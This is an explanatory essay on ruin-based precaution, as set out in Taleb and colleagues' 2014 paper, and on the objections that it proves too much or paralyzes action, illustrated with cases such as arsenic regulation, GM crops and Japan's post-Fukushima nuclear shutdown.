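# Objections to ruin-based precaution: that it proves too much or paralyzes action

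## What is ruin-based precaution, and what are the objections to it?

Ruin-based precaution is the view that avoiding ruin takes priority over weighing costs against benefits. Ruin means a loss from which a system cannot recover, such as human extinction. Someone who holds this view will refuse an action that carries a real chance of irreversible, system-wide destruction, however small the chance and however large the benefits. The view belongs to a family of rules about risk known as the precautionary principle. The best-known statement of ruin-based precaution is a 2014 paper by the essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four co-authors, which argues for severe limits on genetically modified crops. Similar reasoning appears in the debate over advanced artificial intelligence.

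### Weak and strong wordings of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle grew out of environmental policy. West Germany adopted a forerunner, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in the mid-1970s, in response to complaints that regulators waited for proof of harm and the proof came late. Asbestos is the usual example. *Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts that by the time scientists had established the link between asbestos and lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. All versions of the principle therefore hold that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious harm.

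The United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) contains the standard wording of the weak form. When the environment is threatened with serious or irreversible damage, states may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This is a modest commitment because it covers only certain threats and measures, and doesn't require anyone to prove that anything is safe.

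A much more demanding statement came out of a three-day meeting in January 1998 at Wingspread, the Johnson Foundation's headquarters in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American advocacy group, convened the meeting with several partners, and the 32 participants included scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists. Their statement, printed in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". It drops Rio's requirements that the threatened damage be serious and the measures cost-effective. The participants complained that, under existing practice, new products got the benefit of the doubt and victims had to prove what had hurt them.

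Strong wordings are older than Rio. Under the UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982), proponents of an activity likely to pose a significant risk to nature must show that its expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. If the potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activity "should not proceed".

How much a reversed burden of proof demands depends on what the proponent has to show, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) points out in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. The examples he collected differ widely. In the most demanding, the president of Friends of the Earth called on a United States Senate subcommittee in 2002 for risky activities to be stopped until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. A proponent could provide reasonable evidence of safety, but it is hard to see how anyone could show that no damage will occur. Sachs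 (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong form of the principle and characterises it simply as an approach that shifts the burden of proof on safety.

Between the extremes lies a good deal of variety. Sunstein reports a classification by the law professor Richard Stewart with four grades:

- uncertainty does not preclude regulation (roughly Rio);
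- regulators add a margin of safety below the level at which they have found or predicted harm;
- regulators require the best available technology for activities that might do substantial harm, unless the proponent shows that there is no appreciable risk;
- regulators prohibit such activities outright, unless the proponent shows the same.

Five years later Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, counted at least twenty incompatible definitions of the precautionary principle. He accepts the weak ones as truisms that are useful against people who demand certainty before they will act. He criticizes a strong principle that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high, subject only to a minimal test of scientific plausibility. He described that strong principle eleven years before the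 ruin-based version appeared, so his criticisms may or may not apply to the later version.

### Ruin and repeated exposure

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) keep the reversed burden of proof but apply it to fewer cases. They take the long-established idea of ruin from probability theory and insurance.

The textbook illustration is a gambler who loses his entire fortune. If he loses only half, he can keep playing and may recover the money through luck or work. Once he has nothing to stake, he can't play the next hand, however good the odds. An extinct species likewise cannot recover. Probability theorists call such a point an absorbing barrier, meaning that a process that reaches it stays there.

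A barrier of this kind makes small risks behave differently from ordinary ones, because they accumulate. Suppose that each exposure to some hazard carries a probability *p* of ruin. The chance of surviving one exposure is 1 − *p*, the chance of surviving *n* of them in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and so the chance of having met ruin somewhere along the way is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Taleb and colleagues use a one-in-ten-thousand (0.01%) chance of ruin as their example of an individually small risk. Most people would accept that risk once for a decent prize. But the chance of ruin rises to about 9.5% after 1,000 exposures, about 63% after 10,000, and above 99% after 50,000. With unlimited repetition, it approaches certainty for any fixed probability *p* above zero; a smaller *p* only makes this take longer.

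The calculation is sound, but it assumes that the exposure is repeated many times and that the risk per exposure does not fall. A person who takes a one-in-ten-thousand gamble once and then stops has run only a one-in-ten-thousand risk. If people learned enough from each exposure to halve the danger of the next, the total risk would be at most two in ten thousand (the starting risk times the sum of 1, ½, ¼ and so on), even if the exposures went on forever.

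Taleb and colleagues argue that a one-off risk can look misleadingly reasonable. Anyone who accepts one such risk because it is small has the same reason to accept the next. They therefore judge the policy of accepting such risks, which ends in ruin. The risks need not come from a single technology. A society that accepts a thousand different inventions, each with a one in ten thousand chance of ruin, runs the same 9.5% risk. They conclude that "we must consider any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable". The word "genuine" limits this claim, because they hold that some classes of risk have a probability of practically zero, on the ground that the earth has survived trillions of natural variations over some three billion years.

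### Where the 2014 paper applies the principle

The paper's central distinction is between harm and ruin. For harm that a society can recover from, the paper recommends ordinary risk management: estimating probabilities, weighing gains against losses, and insuring or mitigating where possible. It accepts that precaution can be sensible here too, and mentions that there was a precautionary case against cigarettes long before the evidence was conclusive, but it treats precaution as one consideration among several. Precaution becomes decisive only when an action could lead to ruin. In that case, the paper argues, the only acceptable strategy is to refrain from the action or change it until it can no longer cause ruin.

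Two tests decide whether a case belongs to the domain of ruin. One is whether the harm is local, staying where it began, or systemic, spreading through a connected system as a disease does through a population that travels, or a bank failure through banks that have lent to one another. Taleb and colleagues believe analysts can settle this by studying how the parts of the system connect, without knowing what in particular would go wrong. This is a strong claim, and the method depends heavily on it, because it lets them call for a ban without estimating any probability of disaster.

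The other test concerns the statistical shape of the losses, and here the paper separates thin tails from fat tails. The "tail" of a distribution is its range of rare, extreme values. Human body weight has thin tails: no one weighs as much as ten average adults, so no one person matters much to the total weight of a crowd. Wealth has fat tails, and a single individual can own more than the poorest two billion people combined. Heart attacks are thin-tailed in the same sense, since no single day will ever account for 99% of a year's cases. The formal criterion in the paper's appendix is that, for a fat-tailed quantity,

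P(Sₙ > *x*) / P(Mₙ > *x*) → 1 as *x* → ∞,

where Sₙ is the sum of *n* observations and Mₙ is the largest of them. In words, when a total is enormous, the reason is almost always that one item in it was enormous.

With thin tails, damage builds up from many small events, and past records are a fair guide to it. With fat tails, nearly all the damage comes from one event, which may not have happened yet. Taleb and colleagues trace fat tails to interdependence. Independent shocks in separate places largely cancel out, because averages of independent quantities settle into a predictable bell curve, a result known as the central limit theorem. Once the places are connected, a shock in one can set off shocks in others, and the theorem no longer applies. Their example is the financial crash of 2008. Data from the 1980s onward looked so stable that the period became known as "the great moderation",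 while banks were growing more dependent on one another and the system more fragile.

Scale also matters, because harm to anything breakable grows faster than the size of its cause. A fall from ten metres does far more damage than ten falls from one metre. The authors would therefore leave small amounts of pollution to ordinary management and reserve the precautionary principle for impacts that approach the size of the whole system.

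The two tests together give four cases:

| | Local exposure | Systemic exposure |
|---|---|---|
| **Thin tails** | I. Safe | II. Safe, with calculated risks |
| **Fat tails** | III. Safe, with rigorous risk management | IV. The precautionary principle applies |

"Safe" has to mean safe for the system as a whole, since a fat-tailed disaster that stays local can still kill a great many people. Taleb and colleagues shift the burden of proof only in the fourth quadrant, where they require near-certainty of safety before anyone goes ahead. They exempt nuclear power in small quantities because its accidents, though possibly severe, are well studied and much smaller than global. They apply the principle to genetically modified crops because the plants spread and interbreed. Their answer to the charge of paralysis is that the principle covers only harm that is both system-wide and irreversible. It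 has a narrower trigger than Rio's version but is at least as demanding as Wingspread's, since no benefit counts in favour of acting inside the fourth quadrant.

### The claim that ruin has infinite cost

The usual way to compare risky options is by expected value, the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose an invention has a 99% chance of a benefit worth 100 units and a 1% chance of a loss of 1,000. Its expected value is 99 − 10 = 89, so a cost-benefit analyst would recommend it. If the loss were 100,000, the expected value would be 99 − 1,000 = −901, and the analyst would advise against it. Both recommendations depend on the benefits as well as the probabilities.

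Taleb and colleagues argue that this procedure breaks down when one of the outcomes is ruin. They measure harm as the total destruction over the time it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite harm is still infinite, whereas the gains, they say, are "necessarily finite". If ruin replaces the loss in the example above, the invention's expected value becomes minus infinity, even if the chance of ruin drops from 1% to one in a billion or the benefit grows a millionfold.

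They add that uncertainty makes no difference. If the best estimate of the chance of ruin is zero but might be mistaken, allowing for that error makes the chance greater than zero, and the expected harm is infinite again. People also can't wait for conclusive evidence, because the first such evidence would be ruin itself. For these reasons, they demand near-certainty and put the burden of supplying it on the proponent.

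The paper contains two arguments for giving ruin priority, and a reader can accept either one and reject the other. The argument from accumulation requires repeated exposure to a risk that does not fall, but it holds even if human extinction is only a very large finite loss. The argument from infinite cost applies to a single exposure, however unlikely the disaster, but it fails if the cost of ruin is finite or if some gain could also be infinite. Several disputes about ruin-based precaution depend on which argument its defender is using.

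### Three objections

One objection is that the argument proves too much, because the same reasoning would also establish plainly false conclusions. Nobody can show that a new technology has exactly zero chance of causing a catastrophe, so if any such chance were enough for a ban, almost every invention would be banned, including those that people are now very glad to have. *The Cult of Precaution*, a critique of the strong principle in The National Interest, argues that a rule against using any technology until it is "proven harmless" would, taken literally, forbid every recent innovation in food technology.

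The paralysis objection is that a precautionary rule forbids every option, including doing nothing. Sunstein rejects the strong principle because it "leads in no direction at all", since regulation and inaction both create risks and the principle rules out both. Applied to ruin, the objection is that a society might be destroyed by a technology or by not having it, for example in a pandemic that the forbidden research would have stopped.

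The third objection is fanaticism, which in decision theory means letting an arbitrarily small probability of a large enough stake outweigh any certain ordinary good. If ruin is infinitely bad, then avoiding a one-in-a-trillion chance of it outweighs the certain cure of every known disease, and anyone who can think up a remote catastrophe can sway a policy-maker who reasons this way. Critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a slim chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. *The Precautionary Principle*, the web page that collects writings on the subject by Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues, lists a reply that denies any connection.

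## Can the argument from ruin be turned against any new technology?

An argument proves too much when the same reasoning would also establish conclusions that are plainly false. Suppose a town councillor wants to close the public swimming pool because someone could drown in it. Someone could also drown in the river or at home in the bath, so the same reasoning would justify closing the river and banning baths. We can tell that the reasoning is flawed without finding the faulty step. The councillor can give up the argument, accept the absurd result, or name a difference that matters, such as a pool drain that has already trapped two swimmers. That difference then becomes part of his argument, and his opponents can ask whether it really separates the pool from the bath.

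Taleb and colleagues distinguish ruin from harm that a society can recover from. Whether their argument proves too much depends on how many new technologies this distinction exempts from ruin-based precaution.

### How the objection works

The objection starts from the paper's claim that ruin is an infinite harm, so any nonzero chance of it, or any doubt that the chance is zero, outweighs every benefit. Critics add that nobody can show that a new technology has exactly zero chance of causing ruin.

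Testing can't show that a technology's chance of causing disaster is zero, because testers can run only a finite number of trials. If *n* independent trials pass without a disaster, the results are still compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a chance of disaster of up to about 3/*n* per trial. That is three in a million after a million safe trials and three in a billion after a billion. Multiplying either chance by an infinite harm gives an infinite expected harm, so no amount of testing would allow a new technology to pass.

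The paper's standard of proof, "near-certainty", is looser than its argument allows. Most people would call 99.9999% near-certain, so an inventor could seemingly meet the standard. But that figure leaves a one-in-a-million chance of ruin, and if ruin is infinitely bad, that chance is as unacceptable as one in two. Anyone who accepts it is no longer treating ruin as infinitely bad.

The same reasoning applies to old technologies, and even to staying in bed, because nobody can prove that they have exactly zero chance of contributing to a catastrophe. Taleb and colleagues avoid this result by counting only genuine risks of ruin. This requires a way to tell which risks are genuine, and they show theirs in answering five familiar complaints.

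### The road, the monster, the butterfly, the potato and the revolver

The most common objection is that people risk their lives whenever they cross the road, so a rule against risk would keep them at home. Taleb and colleagues answer that pedestrians reduce the danger by looking before they cross, and that one person's death on the road does not lead to more deaths and may even make others more careful. They add that progress has always come from tinkering in which mistakes do limited harm, and that their principle does not restrict such tinkering.

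The argument from ruin doesn't rule out crossing the road, or many inventions, because the harm they can do stays local. A badly designed bridge can kill hundreds of people without threatening humanity. Looking both ways is not what exempts the road, because it only lowers a risk, and the argument holds that lowering a risk of ruin is not enough. Since this reply depends on the harm staying local, it doesn't help an inventor whose product will reach everyone.

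According to the Loch Ness complaint, a precautionary thinker should act as if the monster exists, because nobody has proved that it doesn't. Taleb and colleagues reply that the monster could harm only people in or near Loch Ness, so there would be no reason to invoke the precautionary principle even if it were real. That is true, but a critic can make the same complaint with a global threat. Suppose someone claims, with no evidence, that a new radio frequency will make every human sterile. The alleged harm is worldwide and irreversible, and no one can prove that its probability is zero. Limiting the principle to ruin does not exclude this claim. Excluding it would require a rule about how much evidence a threat needs, and their reply on Loch Ness contains none.

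One objection is that if small causes can have enormous effects, as in the butterfly effect, then scratching one's nose might end life on earth. Taleb and colleagues respond that this kind of chaos occurs in systems with only a few variables, whereas the earth has a vast number of small-scale variables for every large-scale one, so small disturbances rarely grow. They also cite the earth's record of surviving trillions of natural variations.

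I find this the best of the five replies, though it has limits. People can look back only from a planet that survived, so they would find an unbroken record of survival even if most planets like it had perished. The record also contains mass extinctions at intervals of millions of years, as the paper acknowledges. And trillions of trials without ruin still leave a chance of ruin of about one in a trillion per trial. Treating that chance as zero is sensible, but it conflicts with the paper's claim that any uncertainty about ruin makes the expected harm infinite.

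Defenders of genetically modified (GM) crops sometimes point to the potato, which Europeans brought across the Atlantic in the sixteenth century, along with many other species, without ecological disaster. Taleb and colleagues reply that farmers had developed potatoes and tomatoes slowly and locally, and that any serious damage would have stopped the plants from spreading further. But that slow testing took place in the Americas, and the potato had no history in European soil. Elsewhere in their paper, they warn about this kind of move. They say diseases that jump from animals to people are dangerous because the pathogen evolved in a different host, and they note that invasive species are frequently a problem. By their criteria, a sixteenth-century official would have had good reason to turn the potato away.

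They also reply that the potato's success would prove little, because surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe. The logic is sound, because if a technology carried a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin per use, a hundred uses would pass without incident about 99% of the time. A hundred safe uses would therefore be almost no evidence against a risk of that size. Taleb and colleagues conclude that changes to a whole system need a very long history before the absence of harm counts as any evidence of safety.

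However, this strengthens the critics' case. A technology that may not be used cannot build up a long history, so a new technology with systemic effects cannot earn approval through experience. The comparison with Russian roulette also assumes the point in dispute. A player knows that the revolver contains a bullet, whereas the dispute over a new technology is usually about whether it could cause ruin at all.

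### Running five technologies through the criteria

Together, the replies suggest judging a technology by whether its harm can spread through the whole system, whether anyone could reverse that harm, and whether the technology grew by small steps or came from a top-down design. The table applies these criteria to five technologies. The verdicts on nuclear power, vaccines and GM crops are those of Taleb and colleagues. They mention the internet only as an example of good engineering and do not discuss engineered pathogens, so the last two rows extend their criteria to those cases.

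| Technology | Could one failure spread worldwide? | Could people reverse the harm? | How it develops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Not in small quantities | Only in part, since some waste stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years | Top-down | Exempt while small and local; the principle applies at large scale |
| Vaccines | Rarely, though billions may receive the same product | Often not | Top-down | Exempt |
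| GM crops | Yes, through seed and cross-breeding | No, once they mix with wild plants | Top-down | The principle applies |
| The internet | Yes | Doubtful, since so much now depends on it | Engineered, then evolved | The criteria conflict |
| Engineered pathogens | Yes, through infection | No, once infection is widespread | Top-down | The principle applies |

The ruin argument does not prove too much when it is applied to releasing an engineered pathogen. Every criterion supports a ban, and hardly anyone would call one excessive. The argument is harder to apply to a pathogen kept in a sealed laboratory. The harm is local as long as the containment holds, but no containment is perfect. Calling the risk local therefore assumes that an escape is too unlikely to matter, which is an estimate of probability, and the method was meant to work without one.

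The same thing happens with nuclear power. Taleb and colleagues exempt it only in small quantities, and for large ones they would invoke the principle against unseen risks. They leave "direct analysis" to draw the line between small and large and to make sure that the threat always stays local. This is reasonable advice, but that analysis will be ordinary risk assessment, and two competent teams could draw the line in different places.

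Taleb and colleagues use "systemic" in two senses, and whether vaccines pose a systemic risk depends on which one is meant. They exempt vaccines in a single sentence, for lack of systemic risk, and exempt antibiotics on the condition that their use stays local in scale. If "systemic" means that harm passes from one place or person to the next, the vaccine exemption is mostly right, though a few vaccines, such as the oral polio vaccine, contain live viruses that can spread. But when they argue that GM crops threaten health, they use the word differently. They point out that modified corn is in so many processed foods that it affects everyone, and that by 2014 almost 90% of American corn was modified. Corn does not spread from one eater to another, so on this account the health risk is systemic because so many people eat the same thing. By that standard, a vaccine given to billions is systemic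 too.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, commenting on the paper on his blog, draws the distinction more clearly, between risks that strike people independently, such as car crashes, and risks that are highly correlated across a population, such as asteroid impacts and global wars. He agrees that the two call for different treatment, but he is more sceptical of talk about "burden of proof" and "scientific near-certainty", which reminds him of a bet in which people look at only one side. Correlation is a better-defined idea than systemic risk, but it doesn't justify the exemption, because a hidden flaw in a vaccine would harm its recipients together. A defender of vaccines would do better to appeal to their benefits and safety record, though under the paper's argument neither is supposed to settle a case of possible ruin.

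Two of Taleb and colleagues' criteria conflict when applied to the internet. They praise it, along with Wikipedia and the iPhone's app stores, as a system that grows by small changes that people test in real use. But they also argue that interdependence makes ruin more likely, "ultimately to the point of certainty", and few inventions have done more to connect the world's banks, power grids and governments. Their 2014 table of quadrants would place a highly connected system with fat-tailed failures under the precautionary principle, while their preference for evolved systems would exempt it. They do not explain which criterion takes priority.

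The contrast between top-down and bottom-up raises a similar problem. The paper's argument for trusting selective breeding is that a harmful variety tends to die out where it first appears, whereas an engineered one can cover a continent before anyone notices the mistake. This is a good argument about speed and scale, but it does not show that everything engineered belongs in one category. A commenter on Gelman's post asks why a tomato altered with DNA from the same kind of tomato should count as the same risk as one with a flounder gene.

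Settling such questions takes knowledge of the particular technology. Taleb and colleagues argue against this by analogy, saying that people who want to understand the odds at roulette consult a probabilist, not the carpenter who built the wheel. Another of Gelman's commenters points out that a gambler who suspects an unfair wheel would be wise to ask how the carpenter made it. I think the commenter is right about the cases that matter. Probability theory can show that a spreading, irreversible harm deserves special treatment, but a biologist has to find out whether a given plant spreads.

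### Gardiner's conditions for worst-case reasoning

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner started instead from a decision rule called maximin, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of why people shouldn't always follow this rule. Option A yields 7 in one scenario and 6 in another, while option B yields 15 and 5. Maximin favors A, because 6 is greater than 5. But if the first scenario has a 99% probability, A's expected value is 6.99 and B's is 14.90, so choosing A would be absurd.

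Gardiner therefore allows maximin only under conditions that he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- people cannot know the probabilities of the outcomes, or know them only very insecurely;
- they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

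He offers insurance as an everyday case. A household pays a small premium, which it can spare, to avoid a loss it could not afford. He also thinks the principle fits climate change, where people dispute whether the conditions hold, for example which outcomes are unacceptable.

These conditions exclude most of the absurd results. The invented radio-frequency threat is excluded because it isn't realistic. Vaccines are not ruled out, because people care a great deal about the lives they save and the condition about gains is therefore not met. Ruin-based precaution, by contrast, disregards benefits once ruin is possible and applies even when the probabilities are known.

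But the scope of Gardiner's principle depends a good deal on how one reads its condition about gains. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads it as saying that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for them. If human extinction is such an outcome, then every technology with a realistic chance of causing it meets the condition, however valuable the technology is. Gardiner's principle then comes very close to the bounded version of ruin-based precaution, and its scope depends mostly on what counts as a realistic chance.

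*There is no core to precaution* (2009) makes a more basic objection, denying that Gardiner's principle matches people's intuitions even in the central environmental cases. It argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match them better. Those practices are too diverse to be weaker or stronger versions of a single principle. If that is right, Gardiner has described only one of several sensible ways of being careful, but his conditions would be no less useful for answering the objection that the argument from ruin proves too much.

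A less absolute rule gives the worst case extra weight without letting it decide alone. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) develops versions of the precautionary principle of this kind. It grounds them in risk aversion, a special concern with how badly things could go, rather than in a dislike of unknown probabilities. Such a rule can still reject a technology with a serious chance of catastrophe and modest benefits, but it can allow one whose benefits are large enough to outweigh a remote danger.

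### How much evidence should a threat need?

Gardiner's demand for realistic outcomes is a condition about evidence, and the question is how strict such a condition should be. In *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, Carter and Peterson (2014) analyse precautionary rules as prescribing a remedy when an activity meets both a damage condition (how bad the harm would be) and an evidence condition (how good the grounds are for linking the activity to that harm).

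*On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle: Reply to Steglich-Petersen* describes how the precautionary principle fails when its conditions are too easy or too hard to meet. If they are too easy, the principle would have governments act against bicycling because of unsubstantiated claims that it has some nearly negligible bad effect. If they are so strict that they demand absolute certainty of the greatest possible destruction, the principle will never apply.

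The obvious remedy is to require less evidence of danger when the stakes are higher. Carter and Peterson ask the reader to imagine an experimental nuclear reactor whose meltdown would kill ten people in one case and ten billion in another. Surely weaker evidence should be enough to stop the reactor in the second case. We cannot explain this difference with a rule that demands the same evidence in both.

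The difficulty with a sliding standard is that someone has to decide how severe the damage would be. Carter and Peterson give the example of a salmon species going extinct in Alaska, which an environmental regulator would call severe and a construction company would not. If a harm counts as severe whenever anyone considers it so, the standard of evidence drops for almost everything. If everyone's view counts equally, they argue, the entrenched positions of developers and regulators average out to about the same severity however bad the damage would actually be, so the standard no longer varies with the stakes. If the context determines whose view counts, someone still has to decide whose view that is in each case.

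The philosopher Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen replied to Carter and Peterson that every rule about costs and values has to settle whose interests count, and that political institutions do this all the time. Carter and Peterson agree that politics can handle applying a clear rule, but they insist that their puzzle is about how to formulate the rule.

I think this part of the dilemma is much weaker when the harm is ruin. The construction company's directors might not care about losing a salmon species, but they would care about the end of humanity. Because almost everyone agrees that extinction is severe, the bounded version can require less evidence as the stakes rise without arguing over whose interests to count. But the standard may fall too far. If ruin counts as an infinite loss and the evidence required shrinks in proportion, no evidence is required at all, and even the baseless claim about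 the radio frequency meets the standard. The bounded version therefore needs a minimum standard of evidence that applies however high the stakes are.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the bioethicist David Resnik describes one kind of floor: he would take reasonable measures against threats that are both serious and plausible. A threat is plausible if scientific arguments support it, for instance because it coheres with what is known or resembles something that has happened before. This differs from a minimum probability, since Resnik accepts that a plausible threat can be almost certain not to happen. The approach suits new technologies, for which nobody has reliable probabilities, but it relies heavily on the judgment of whoever decides what is plausible. In the discussion on Gelman's blog, one commenter argues that most biologists give the dangers of GM crops little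 credence because they know of no likely mechanism. Another answers that nuclear scientists underestimated the risks of radiation for years, partly because their careers depended on doing so.

### What the bounded version must assume

Rupert Read argues in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* that precaution escapes the usual criticisms when it is limited to serious and scalable threats, meaning those whose downside could be indefinitely bad. Read co-wrote the 2014 paper, and this is a later form of the same defence. In Carter and Peterson's terms, it tightens the damage condition. That is enough to answer the complaint about crossing the road. It also rules out the strong principle that Sunstein criticised, which proves far too much because it applies to any possible risk to health.

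The argument from infinite cost proves too much even when its defenders apply it only to ruin, because anyone can describe some path from a new technology to ruin, and nobody can show that the path has a probability of exactly zero. The argument from accumulation does better because it distinguishes between small risks and very small ones. A thousand inventions that each carry a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin have a combined risk of about one in a billion, which gives little reason to stop any of them. But a defender who relies on accumulation has to estimate roughly how large each risk is.

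So the bounded version can escape the objection if its defenders meet two conditions. They must treat some chances of ruin as if they were zero, which means giving up the claim that any uncertainty about ruin settles the matter. They must also have positive grounds, such as a known mechanism or a close precedent, for thinking that a particular technology could cause harm that spreads and cannot be undone. Engineered pathogens easily meet the second condition, since natural pandemics provide both the mechanism and the precedent. With GM crops and advanced AI, the two sides disagree about the mechanism, and a general argument about ruin cannot settle that disagreement.

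## What should be done when every option carries serious risk?

A regulator with good evidence that a product could do serious harm may still not know whether to ban it, because a ban could also do serious harm. Similarly, a surgeon who refuses to perform a risky operation leaves the patient with the disease. Risk analysts use the term "countervailing risk" for a danger that a precaution creates or leaves in place. Sunstein's paralysis objection is that such risks are nearly always present, so a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance.

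### How a strong principle comes to forbid everything

Sunstein points out that regulation creates risks too. If a ban might cause deaths, the strong precautionary principle counts against the ban for the same reason it counts against the product. A partial ban brings some of both risks, and doing nothing leaves the original risk in place. The regulator has to choose one of these options, but the principle rules out all of them.

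The argument depends on countervailing risks being common, and Sunstein offers many examples. Long trials protect patients from dangerous medicines, but patients whom a good medicine would have saved may die waiting. Ground-level ozone appears to damage health, but there is evidence that it also reduces cataracts and skin cancer. Countervailing risks arise even with asbestos, the usual example of precaution that came too late. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most products containing it in 1989, and two years later a federal appeals court noted that many of the likely substitutes also cause cancer.

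Arsenic in drinking water is one example. The United States allowed 50 parts per billion, and the Clinton administration sought to cut the limit to 10. Sunstein reports that the old limit may have caused as many as 112 deaths a year. At the low end of the estimates, the new limit might save only five lives a year. The new limit would cost more than $200 million a year.

That money could itself cost lives. Richer people tend to be healthier, so a rule that makes people poorer may shorten some of their lives even if it works exactly as intended. Researchers dispute the size of this effect, and some think it unlikely to matter. Sunstein cites estimates of one death for every $7.25 million or $15 million of regulatory spending, and *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), his shorter version of the argument, adds one of $50 million. He does not endorse any of them. Applied to $200 million a year, they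 give the following results:

| Spending that leads to one death | Deaths per year from the new limit's cost |
|---|---|
| $7.25 million | about 28 |
| $15 million | about 13 |
| $50 million | 4 |

The new limit is worth having on all three estimates if it saves 112 lives a year, but if it saves five, two of the estimates imply that it kills more people than it saves. Private wells are a further danger. Christine Todd Whitman, who ran the EPA in 2001, said that the cost of removing arsenic had forced some water companies to close in places where natural levels reached 700 parts per billion or more. Their customers dug wells, and the well water was even worse.

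A regulator with these figures can still decide by estimating the deaths on each side and comparing them. The strong principle doesn't help her do this, because it treats any plausible risk as a reason to stop, whether it involves five deaths or a hundred. Sunstein accepts that someone could amend the principle to compare risks, but it would then look much like the weighing of costs and benefits that it was meant to replace. Later writers turned his objection into a formal test called the consistency requirement, under which a version of the principle must not both recommend and forbid the same measure.

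Sunstein also concludes that no society can be highly precautionary about every risk. He cites research by Jonathan Wiener and Michael Rogers, which found that Europe had been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef but less cautious about mad cow disease. A government that calls its policy precautionary has therefore chosen which risks to be careful about on some basis other than the precautionary principle.

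### Two ways to defend the strong principle

Defenders who, like Sachs, treat the principle as a burden of proof can reply that it applies to people who want to build or sell something, not to regulators. On this reading, a drug company has to show its medicine is safe, but the agency doesn't have to show that delay is safe. This removes the contradiction, but only by not counting the patients who die waiting for the medicine. Sunstein thinks people overlook such deaths partly for psychological reasons, such as feeling losses more keenly than missed gains.

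Another defence is to interpret the principle as maximin, the worst-case rule that Gardiner adapted. In the arsenic case, the worst outcome is 112 deaths a year under the old limit and about 28 from the cost of the new one, so maximin favours the stricter limit, provided that few people switch to contaminated wells.

Sunstein finds this suggestion plausible but has three objections. People who mean maximin should defend it by name, since it is a different principle. Following maximin could distort priorities, because regulators would assume the worst about poorly understood dangers and neglect better understood ones that may kill more people. And research often makes uncertain risks measurable, so funding it may be better than acting on the worst case, especially if acting creates dangers of its own.

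### Japan's nuclear shutdown after Fukushima

After a tsunami led to a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in March 2011, Japan's other nuclear plants shut down, utilities replaced their output with fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose. Prices rose more in some regions than in others, depending on how much each had relied on nuclear power. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) used these differences to help isolate the effect of price on people's health. They found that people responded to higher prices by using less energy, and that more of them died in very cold weather, when heating protects life.

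An earlier draft, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), put the toll at about 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014. That figure covers 21 large cities with 28% of Japan's population, so the national toll would be higher. The draft compared it with about 1,232 deaths from the accident and concluded that the shutdown had killed more people. World Nuclear News, in *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds*, explained that the accident deaths came from the evacuation and that none were recorded as a direct result of the accident itself.

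The comparison is easy to misread because evacuation was itself a precaution, and both figures count people who died after attempts to protect them from nuclear accidents. Sunstein raises a similar doubt about the Soviet decision to relocate 400,000 people after Chernobyl. He quotes a radiation specialist who thought the authorities should have weighed the anxiety, depression and suicides that relocation caused against the harm it may have prevented.

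The shutdown could only make another accident less likely. On the draft's figures, if it was certain to prevent a second Fukushima, it would have prevented about as many deaths as it caused in those 21 cities. If the chance of a second accident was one in a hundred, it would have saved about 12 lives on average. This is strong evidence that the shutdown caused more deaths than it prevented, but it isn't conclusive. An accident near a larger city could have been much worse, and a count of deaths leaves out contaminated land and lost homes. However, the estimate of deaths from the shutdown covers only those in cold weather, so it omits any from the pollution that the extra fossil fuels produced.

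The abstract of the published version drops the comparison with the accident and reports only the deaths in cold weather. That result is more useful for judging precaution because it shows a countervailing risk that killed people. But the deaths depended on how Japan carried out the shutdown. The government could have kept the reactors closed and paid for poorer households' heating. A countervailing risk may therefore be a reason to improve a precaution rather than abandon it.

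### What limiting precaution to ruin achieves

Sunstein attacks a strong precautionary principle that does not separate local harm from systemic ruin. Taleb and colleagues apply theirs only to systemic ruin, so most of his examples don't apply to it. Arsenic, asbestos and slow drug approval can each kill many people, but none of them threatens human survival, so this narrower version leaves all three to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. It treats an accident like Fukushima the same way, so the deaths from Japan's nuclear shutdown don't count against it.

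With two options, acting and refraining, the bounded version gives these results:

| | Refraining carries no risk of ruin | Refraining carries a risk of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| **Acting carries no risk of ruin** | Weigh costs and benefits | Act |
| **Acting carries a risk of ruin** | Refrain | No answer |

The principle can require action as well as restraint. If astronomers discovered an asteroid on course to end civilization and a rocket could safely divert it, not launching it would be the ruinous choice. The bounded version would then require a launch, whatever the price.

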